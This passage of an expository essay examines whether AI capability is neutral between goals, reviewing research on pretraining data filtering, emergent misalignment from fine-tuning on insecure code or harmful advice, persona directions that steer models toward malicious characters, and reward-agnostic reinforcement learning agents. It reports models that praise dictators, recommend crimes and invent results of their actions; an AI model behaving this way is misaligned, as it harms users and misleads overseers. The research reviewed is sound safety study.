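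This pattern fits Yuan and colleagues' view that training adds little where the original model already does well, and Zhang and colleagues use it to reconcile the two sides of the dispute about reinforcement learning. It also complicates the idea of measuring how much training redirection takes, because a developer who can't reach a distant objective by training on it directly can sometimes reach it by training on easier problems first. A failure to redirect a model may therefore mean only that nobody provided the intermediate steps.

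The researchers also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower selection. With the same amount of computation, mid-training combined with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. They cite work in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning data, improved about as much under reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. Training data would then explain much of the difference between the two families in the studies of tiny updates and random rewards, which would support the reuse reading.

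### Removing a subject at scale

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to a hazardous area of biology out of the training data of much larger models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and used filtered data for only some of them. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. These shares are high because the researchers accepted removing some harmless documents to avoid missing relevant ones.

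The researchers measured the effect with questions written as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately, and did worse than the unfiltered model when they could compare the options. They showed no loss of ability on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

They then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after ordinary pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered models' performance.

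The earlier methods left knowledge that a little training could elicit, while the filtered models had to learn it. The results support the reuse reading because the amount of retraining needed depended heavily on what the pretraining data contained.

But the filtered models mainly lacked facts. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they answered well, so the filter had left their general ability to read and reason about the subject intact. A gap of this kind can't count against the view that capability is neutral between goals.

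Resisting 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is also less impressive than it sounds. That is less than 0.06% of what the models had read in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. The unfiltered model used for comparison didn't have much knowledge of the subject, because the researchers trained it only until it got 50% on a test where guessing gives 25%. They studied one subject, with models that had no instruction tuning. They also didn't measure how fast an untrained network would learn the same material, so the result doesn't show how much the filtered models' general competence helped them learn it.

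*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the effect of filtering as lost computation. For the largest models, removing whole documents made training on the filtered subject about 30 times less effective, while removing individual tokens, wherever they occurred, made it more than 7,000 times less effective. The difference suggests that models learn a great deal from passing mentions in other documents, as Hernandez and colleagues' models may have done from traces of Python. Token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology, which borders on the filtered subject, and had no effect on more distant subjects.

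Both kinds of filtering also became more effective as the researchers used more computation for pretraining. If general competence could replace text about a subject, one might expect removing that text to affect larger models less. However, the researchers measured how well a model predicts text in the field, which depends on knowing names and findings that nobody could guess. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger model would have more trouble learning a method it had never practised.

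Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies than against knowledge. Other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the pretraining data and then gave the models safety training, but some of these models were easier to misuse than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove.

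If they are right, a goal might behave more like a tendency than a fact. A developer could remove every example of someone pursuing a certain goal, and the model might still adopt it after little training, using skills learned from examples of people pursuing other goals. That would support the view that capability is neutral between goals, even if competence at each task still depended on practice. This is still a conjecture, because these teams filtered out harmful subjects and styles, and none of them removed a goal from the data and then measured how much training a model needed to pursue it.

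## Fine-tuning that changes a model's goals or character

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a new task, but target-neutrality is also a claim about goals. Suppose two programmers who know the language equally well are each asked for a web page that looks up customers by name, and both deliver a page that works. One wants the shop's data to be safe, while the other leaves a security gap so he can steal it later. They have done the same task with different goals, and the difference will show again when the next client asks for something else. Making them use a version of Python that counts from one would change their task but not their goals.

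In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) define a goal as an internal state that comes before the action, allows different means and lasts until the action is finished. They found such states in a 32-billion-parameter coding model, for steps like checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they copied the state into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step there. They propose that the model keeps rereading its instructions as it writes, instead of carrying the goal forward. Anyone can replace such a goal by editing the prompt. But no client asked for the dishonest programmer's goal, so a model with a goal like his would have to store it in its parameters.

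### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on insecure code can change how a model answers questions unrelated to code. Their dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. A model fine-tuned on it might praise dictators or recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

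Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The second control matters more because both versions of the dataset teach the model to write flawed code, but only the original shows a programmer deceiving the person who asked for it. The model seems to have learned something about the code's author as well as how to write flawed code.

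The result of the second control may not hold for smaller models. In Nadaf's tests of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. He found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but not in the answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) give comparable rates for four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 answers containing subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then collected 240 answers to eight unrelated questions. Another language model scored these answers, and those that were harmful but coherent counted as misaligned. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

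| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Good advice, highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 0.0 |

A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 240, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the change. But the questions were designed to draw out misaligned answers, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

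### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

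The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened the ones most likely to give bad answers. On this account, the change spread because those characters also behave badly in other ways.

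The misalignment does not seem to depend on eroding the model's safety training. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. Because rewards convey so little information, the researchers take this result as a sign that the bad character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

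The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on the 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Those steps amount to 140 examples, although the paper's text gives 120 and a table lists 200. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, even though its general character had mostly recovered. This suggests that general character and the habit of writing insecure code are at least partly separable.

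The 6,000 examples used to cause misalignment were the full dataset, and nobody had looked for the minimum, so comparing them with the 140 used for recovery doesn't show that misalignment takes more data. Wang and colleagues found that 1,500 pieces of bad health advice mixed with 4,500 good ones were enough to cause some misalignment, though insecure code had to make up three quarters of the mixture.

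### One direction, one small adapter

The number of parameters needed is also small. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Edward Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Soligo and colleagues found a single direction by taking the difference between a model's average activity on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

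Nadaf showed that the relevant structure can exist before the harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how the model's activity differed. He then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while blocking the few directions that captured this difference. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the blocking, and blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have hindered all learning from the fine-tuning, not only the spread of misalignment beyond that advice. Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment can't show whether the structure came from pretraining.

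### A swapped goal or a selected character

A believer in target-neutrality can cite how little had to change. Flint's robot stores its target in a few memory registers, and a single direction that turns a helpful assistant into a malicious one closely resembles a register. The effect also appears on topics the fine-tuning didn't cover, as one would expect if that direction set the goal for the rest of the model's abilities.

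A defender of reuse would answer that pretraining had already determined which characters fine-tuning could produce. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate many characters from their pretraining text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the Assistant a different character, but only one the model can already play. That fits the intermediate position, in which a model is neutral only between goals its data makes plausible.

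Vetter and colleagues traced the features behind misalignment to stories about villains, domination and harmful power, which recurred among the web documents that activated those features most. They ran a million documents through the models as a stand-in for the actual pretraining data, which isn't public. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Perhaps the model has to be trained on examples of the Assistant itself answering as a villain, although Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that the phrasing of machine-written text explains the difference.

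It is also unclear whether these models have acquired a goal at all. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Someone who wanted to harm the user would probably be less open about it. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and fine-tuning on different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. This looks more like a change of manner than a stable aim. Target-neutrality is about whether a model would use its full competence to cause harm over many steps, and answers to single questions can't show that.

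Fine-tuning may also have damaged the models. In Vetter and colleagues' tests, 4 to 18% of the misaligned models' answers were incoherent, compared with 1 to 8% for models fine-tuned on good advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning impairs a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as shifting the Assistant towards a harmful one. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep portraying other characters as before. If the Assistant still turned harmful, damage would not be necessary for the effect. But if much of the effect came from damage, it would be weak evidence about redirecting a model whose abilities are intact.

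The idea that training selects a character may also fit future models less well. In a LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter says an especially important question is whether models will stay so character-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. Long training on outcomes might produce aims that no character in the pretraining text had.

### What pretraining text says about AI

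If fine-tuning selects among characters in the text, changing what the text says about AI systems should change how an AI assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. One model had ordinary data, and a second had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The second column of figures covers scenarios with no matching documents in the training data.

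| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, main scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time. The models that picked it 45% and 51% of the time may therefore have had no clear inclination, so they are weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model bad. The drop to 9% is much better evidence that pretraining text can give a model a disposition, and the drop carried over to scenarios the added documents didn't describe.

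The difference lasted through later training. All four models went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, with more than two million conversations. After this training, when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to the bad behaviour made it easier to train away.

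Two of the paper's results make dispositions look easier to change. Adding 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI at the end of pretraining, less than 0.1% of the total, worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout. After the later training, the rates were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. The documents also gave no measurable protection against emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning on harmful data, even though the disposition they instilled had survived training on millions of ordinary conversations.

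*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a less favourable result for late changes. It tested 3-billion-parameter models, with first-person reflections on values added to about 10% of their pretraining documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start followed the intended values better than models trained on them only near the end, and only the early-trained models improved on dilemmas about AI risk. The two papers used different documents and tests, so timing may matter for some dispositions and not others.

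How well a disposition lasts also depends on later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models learned compassion for animals late in pretraining. Training them to be helpful then weakened that compassion, while training them to write code preserved it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that later training amplifies whichever opinion is already more common in the data. It also found that models with similar preferences can respond differently to the same attempt to change those preferences. A model's present behaviour therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much training a new goal would need.

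### Elasticity towards pretraining

Under target-neutrality, if two dispositions are equally hard to state and carry out, moving a model from the first to the second should take as much training as moving it back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on ordinary instructions, truthful answers or safe conversations, and saved each model after one third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Moving back towards the pretrained model gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.1% and about 30%.

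The consistency is impressive, but training loss is a flawed measure because it can't fall below the unpredictability of the text being learned. If a model's early answers are simpler or more repetitive than its later ones, training on them gives a lower loss regardless of the starting point. A better test would train one separate model on both sets of answers and compare how hard each is to learn, or count the examples needed in each direction.

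Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to the pretrained distribution "elasticity". Their theory compares it to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. If a model has learned from datasets D₁ and D₂ and further training disturbs it, then roughly

|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much further the model's distribution moves from it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the model should move away from the fine-tuning data 10,000 times as far. But the theorem treats the model as learning from all the datasets together. Developers train on one after the other, which can give the most recent data more influence than its size suggests.

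In a second experiment, they trained models to continue film reviews positively or to answer safely, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, then gave them a small amount of training to do the opposite. Models given more of the first training lost its effects faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. This initial decline was steeper for larger models and for versions of one model that had more pretraining. This resembles Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes a model's performance more fragile under fine-tuning.

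If elasticity is real, it counts against strict target-neutrality, because the amount of training needed to produce a disposition would depend on how close that disposition is to the pretraining data. But elasticity doesn't explain every easy reversal. When Wang and colleagues restored their misaligned GPT-4o, they moved it back towards the assistant its developers had trained after pretraining. Models may return easily to any disposition they have recently had, in which case elasticity would depend partly on later training and not only on the pretraining text.

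### Using existing skills for a given goal

Target-neutrality also implies that a model will use its skills fully for whatever goal it receives. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far models do this. They compare what a model achieves with what its own skills would allow:

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the result it would get if it made full use of its skills. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses the skills it has.

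In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure blocks as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some error. A tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres high on average. If the model can choose from four blocks and measure them perfectly, the tallest tower averages 17 centimetres. A model that could measure perfectly but whose towers averaged 16.2 would score (16.2 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.6. To estimate R* for a real model, the researchers separately tested how accurately it measured blocks, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size.

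The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others with blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its skills allowed.

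Stating an objective was not enough to make these models apply all their relevant competence to it. A model that is equally careless about everything would also score below 1, so this doesn't show that the models favour some goals over others. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. They tested only models available in early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions.

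The measure could, however, test for neutrality if only the goal changed and the skills needed stayed the same. A researcher could ask for the shortest tower instead of the tallest, or for two towers as unequal as possible instead of as equal as possible. Both versions need the same measuring and planning, and R* already accounts for the model's skill, so a lower score on the less usual goal would come from how the model uses its skills, not from a lack of them. Everitt and colleagues measured only goals stated in the prompt, but they say that the same framework applies directly to fine-tuned models. Researchers could use it to test whether a model fine-tuned on bad advice works as hard for its new character as it did for its old one.

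## Agents trained to accept any reward

Language models can take on many objectives, although nobody trained them to be neutral between them. Some reinforcement learning researchers deliberately train agents for this neutrality. The agents first learn about an environment without any reward, then pursue whatever reward someone supplies. Because neutrality is the aim, the designers can state how much extra data or memory it requires and how much it reduces performance.

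### Planning and stored solutions

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that this kind of neutrality is possible but inefficient. He describes an agent with three separate parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function scores the results, and a planner searches for the actions whose results score highest. Replacing the reward function gives the agent a new goal and leaves the other two parts working as well as before, so the agent has full run-time orthogonality.

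The drawback is that the planner has to search again at every step, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Developers therefore often train a policy, a network that maps situations directly to actions. Millidge calls the search direct optimisation and the trained policy amortised optimisation, because training spreads the work of finding good solutions over all the later uses. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while a network that picks moves without searching needs millions of games to learn from. But if the goal changes to losing as quickly as possible, the searching program needs only a change of sign in its score, whereas what the network has learned about winning moves is little help in finding the moves that lose fastest.

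An agent trained on a single reward keeps only the information about the world that this reward depends on, and it can't recover the rest if its goal later changes. To be able to take on any goal, an agent has to keep information it may never use and do without shortcuts that work for only some goals. Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off, and that most practical systems will fall somewhere in the middle. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fell in the middle because it used a trained network to suggest moves and a search to choose among them.

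Developers of language models face the same choice. Suppose a developer has a network that scores answers, like the one in the GPT-2 experiment. The developer can have the model write a hundred answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. This takes no training, even if the developer later switches to a different score, but it multiplies the computation for every question. Or the developer can train the model on the scores, so that one answer is usually enough, but then switching to a different score takes a new training run.

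Millidge's distinction also shows that quick redirection is poor evidence of target-neutrality. A pure planner is target-neutral however long it searches, because the search is part of the work of achieving the objective. A policy with many stored solutions might switch instantly between familiar goals but fail completely at an unfamiliar one.

Millidge is discussing a single agent that can change goals while it runs. It is correct to reply that the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, and that an inefficient agent is still possible, but this doesn't refute his argument. Even Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis would hold if someone could build a separate, efficient specialist for each goal.

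Another, intermediate reply is that pretrained models are flexible between the goals their data makes plausible, which include most goals that people have. Some of this flexibility probably survives reinforcement learning. In Millidge's terms, pretraining on text would then amortise over a very large range of goals. This would require a larger model and more data, and the model would still have no stored solutions for goals that nobody writes about.

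### Selection pressure

In 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated orthogonality, discussed which goals would survive among competing agents. The essay that started the discussion argued that an agent that improves itself and competes with others would not keep a goal as simple as making paperclips. It said that goals that lead an agent to become more intelligent, keep its options open and improve its model of the world would have an advantage, as fitter organisms do. The essay accepted the weak form of orthogonality and offered this argument against the strong form.

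A defender of the thesis answered that even its strong form is about building a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence. He said it doesn't mean that all goals are equally likely in minds that grow through training or competition, and that they obviously aren't. He added that the thesis only has to hold in a universe without competing agents. The essay's author replied that this restriction mattered because the essay was about agents that do compete. Another participant suggested calling the claim about agents that actually arise "empirical orthogonality", to avoid confusing it with the thesis.

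The participants also discussed whether pressure towards intelligence would change an agent's final goal. A paperclip maximiser could spend nearly all its existence becoming more capable and make paperclips only at the end. One participant countered by describing a mind in which a simple component scores possible futures while the other components keep getting smarter. Those components might develop drives of their own and steer the agent more than the scoring component does. If so, it might be hard to keep the planner and reward separate in Millidge's agent as the planner becomes more capable.

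We can learn little about target-neutrality from selection pressure, because competition could eliminate nearly every goal even if each agent's competence would have served any goal equally well. On the defender's reading, the experiments on pretrained models also can't test strong orthogonality, because training produced those models and nobody designed them from a deep understanding of intelligence. The experiments can still provide evidence against target-neutrality.

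### Exploring for every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculated how much more an agent must explore to be ready for any reward. Their environment has S states and A possible actions in each, and the agent doesn't know in advance where its actions lead. In the first phase, it explores in episodes of H steps and receives no reward. In the second, someone names a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the agent fail, and the agent must use the data it already has to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

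Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed is

S · A · H² / ε² for one reward known in advance

S² · A · H² / ε², at least, for every possible reward

With 100 states and 10 actions, S · A is 1,000 and S² · A is 100,000. If exploring for one known reward took 10,000 episodes, exploring for all possible rewards would take about a million. Doubling the number of states would double the episodes needed for one reward and quadruple those needed for all rewards.

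The extra factor of S comes from how much the agent has to learn about each action. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a state whose actions all lead to the same large set of final states, with slightly different probabilities. For a known reward, the agent only has to estimate one number per action, the average reward that follows it. To be ready for any reward, it has to learn nearly the whole list of probabilities, because each part of the list matters for some reward. In the example with 100 states, the full transition table has 100 × 10 × 100 entries, which is the same 100,000.

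Their method assigns a reward for reaching each state at each step, learns policies that earn it, and then collects data by following policies chosen at random from this set. It leaves out states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect the total reward. The method's guarantee matches the S² growth only when ε is very small, because it also contains a term that grows with S⁴/ε. With 100 states, that term is the larger one unless ε is below 1/10,000, or lower still in longer episodes. At ordinary accuracy, the figure of a million episodes is therefore closer to a minimum than to the number the guarantee requires.

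The agent does this extra exploration only once. With 100 states, exploring for all rewards together would take about as many episodes as exploring separately for 100 known rewards, so it takes fewer episodes overall once the agent has more than roughly a hundred goals. The minimum applies only to an agent that must be ready for every possible reward. Jin and colleagues left open whether a smaller set of rewards, fixed in advance, would require less exploration. If it does, an agent that is neutral only between plausible goals could need much less exploration than a fully neutral one.

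These figures don't carry over directly to neural networks. In Jin and colleagues' environment, what the agent learns about one state gives it no information about any other. A network can use similarities between states, which might greatly reduce the extra exploration.

### Forward-backward representations

The agent in that framework still has to plan for each new reward. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) tried to remove this step too by training an agent that has a policy ready for any reward.

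They start from the visits that a policy will make. Let x be any state together with an action taken there, and let M(s, a, x) be the expected number of visits to x after the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected total reward after that action is then

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) · r(x)

M depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so an agent can learn it before anyone has chosen a reward. The difficulty is that the best policy differs between rewards. Touati and Ollivier therefore label each policy with a list of d numbers, z, and train two networks, F and B, to predict the visits of all these policies:

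M_z(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x)

Each network outputs d numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding the results. (The full formula also weights each x by how common it is in the training data.) F describes where an action leads, and B describes how x can be reached.

When someone supplies a reward, the agent computes

z = average of r(x) · B(x) over the training data

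and in each state it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This requires no further training and no search. It works because F(s, a, z) · z is also the expected total reward, Q, of the policy labelled z. The policy always picks the best action by its own correct estimates, which is what makes a policy optimal.

Setting z to B(x) sends the agent to position x. Adding the B of a second position sends it to whichever is nearer, and subtracting a multiple of a position's B makes the agent avoid that position. Touati and Ollivier showed this behaviour in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. When the task was only to reach a goal, the agent with the best choice of d did as well as agents trained specifically for that.

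The weakness is that z has only d numbers. Suppose the agent visited the four rooms of a corridor equally often, and B is a single number, −1 in the two rooms on the left and +1 in the two on the right. A reward of 4 in either right-hand room gives z = 1, so the agent can't tell these two goals apart. If one right-hand room has a reward of 4 and the other a penalty of 4, z is 0 and the agent behaves as if there were no reward. In Touati and Ollivier's words, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

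To avoid all such losses, d must be at least the number of combinations of states and actions. With 100 states and 10 actions, z would need 1,000 numbers, as many as a complete list of the rewards. The agent can't handle every reward with an input much shorter than the reward itself, which resembles the limit on redirecting a model to an arbitrary list of answers. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* similarly describes the guarantee as covering rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that practical rewards may fall outside this set, which hurts performance.

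Touati and Ollivier expect training with a smaller d to favour rewards that vary smoothly over long distances and to blur local details. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and the blurring was much weaker with d = 75. An agent could therefore do better on one of two goals that are equally easy to state and to pursue, because only that one fits the features. This departs from target-neutrality, but it comes from the layout of the environment and the size of z, and the training data contains no familiar goals to favour.

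Touati and Ollivier also warn that preparing for every reward may be too general an aim in a large environment. They suggest restricting B to the parts of the state that rewards are likely to depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man, they gave B only the player's position, so their agent was neutral only between rewards that depend on that position alone.

### Limits of one representation

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that if d is smaller than the number of states times the number of actions, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the agent's estimates of Q. That product is infinite when positions and speeds vary continuously, so no finite d is large enough. Errors in Q don't always make the agent choose badly, since it only has to rank its actions correctly, but they remove the guarantee that its policy is optimal.

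Training may also fail to find the right F and B. The policies depend on F, but F has to predict the visits those policies make, so each change to F alters what it should predict. In a test with three states and three actions, the networks still hadn't settled on the correct values after 100,000 training steps.

Zheng and colleagues' alternative learns the visits of one fixed policy, the one that produced the training data, and improves on that policy once for each new reward. It converged in the small test and scored higher on average than the original method in eight of ten benchmark environments, though some differences were tiny. The paper gives the average improvement as 24% in one place and about 40% in another.

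The simpler agent still accepts any reward, but it starts every goal from the same recorded behaviour, so it favours goals that this behaviour already nearly achieves. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fall short when a goal requires several rounds of improvement. In practice, it mostly did better than the original method, which aims to find the best policy for every reward. That result fits Millidge's claim that full flexibility involves a trade-off, although part of the original method's trouble may come from how researchers train it rather than from its aim.

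### Meta Motivo

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applied forward-backward representations to a much harder problem, controlling a simulated human body. Its model, Meta Motivo, sends the body 69 motor commands 30 times a second. Meta Motivo is a behavioral foundation model, which *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines as an agent that can immediately produce nearly optimal policies for a broad family of rewards in one fixed environment.

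Forward-backward training alone tends to collapse into a few useless policies when the data covers too little of the environment. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore trained their model, Meta Motivo, with about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people moving, such as walking and dancing. They also trained a separate network to tell the model's movements from the recorded ones, and trained the model to produce movements that this network couldn't tell apart from the recordings. Meta Motivo accepts any reward, but its designers deliberately biased it towards moving like a person.

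The tests covered 45 rewards for different behaviours, 50 poses for the model to reach, and recorded motions for it to copy. The table compares two sizes of the model with agents trained separately for each task, and with a planner that could try out actions in the simulator itself.

| Test | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters | Planner | Trained for the one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
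| Rewards, average total | 151.7 | 179.9 | 178.5 | 249.7 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 73% | 98% |
| New motions copied | 83% | 84% | not tested | 94% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the smaller model averages 73.4% of the specialists' performance across seven measures. Four of these measures concern copying motions, which the model does best. Giving equal weight to rewards, poses and motions would lower the average to about 68%. On rewards alone, the smaller model reached 61% of the specialists' level and the larger one 72%. These comparisons are strict because the specialists' results for rewards and poses are the best of five runs.

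The specialists also needed a new training run for each reward. The paper gives a budget of 30 million interaction steps for methods that learn in the simulator. If each specialist used the full budget, the 45 rewards would have taken 1.35 billion steps, compared with 30 million for the smaller Meta Motivo. As in Jin and colleagues' calculation, neutrality is efficient only for a developer with many goals.

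The planner's results directly measure Millidge's trade-off. It earned 17.8% more reward than the smaller model, but it took at least 30 minutes per 300-step episode, compared with 12 seconds for the model, including the time to compute z. The larger model then matched the planner's reward without searching, so a bigger network can evidently store solutions for many goals well enough to replace a slow search. Both performed far worse than the specialists, so the planner's flexibility also came with worse performance, at least with the amount of searching it could do.

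Human evaluation was more favourable. Fifty evaluators watched clips of the smaller model and the specialists and judged that both performed the rewarded behaviours about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists in only 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to hold one's arms, and the recordings supplied such details. This bias helps when the person writing the reward wants human movement, but it would hinder a goal that requires moving differently.

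Meta Motivo performs poorly on tasks that require movements unlike those in the recordings, such as moving on the ground. The reuse reading predicts this, but movements on the ground may also be harder to control. Comparing Meta Motivo with the specialists, which learn each task from scratch, is a fairer test. If its score falls relative to theirs as the rewarded movement becomes less like the recordings, difficulty alone can't explain the decline.

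*A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes FB-AWARE, an extension of forward-backward representations that predates Meta Motivo. In FB-AWARE, the finer features of a task depend on its coarser ones, so the features can adapt to the reward. The later *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on Meta Motivo's training method for humanoid robots. It responds immediately to new rewards and, when the first response isn't good enough, can use a small amount of further experience to adjust the behaviour, which is called few-shot adaptation.
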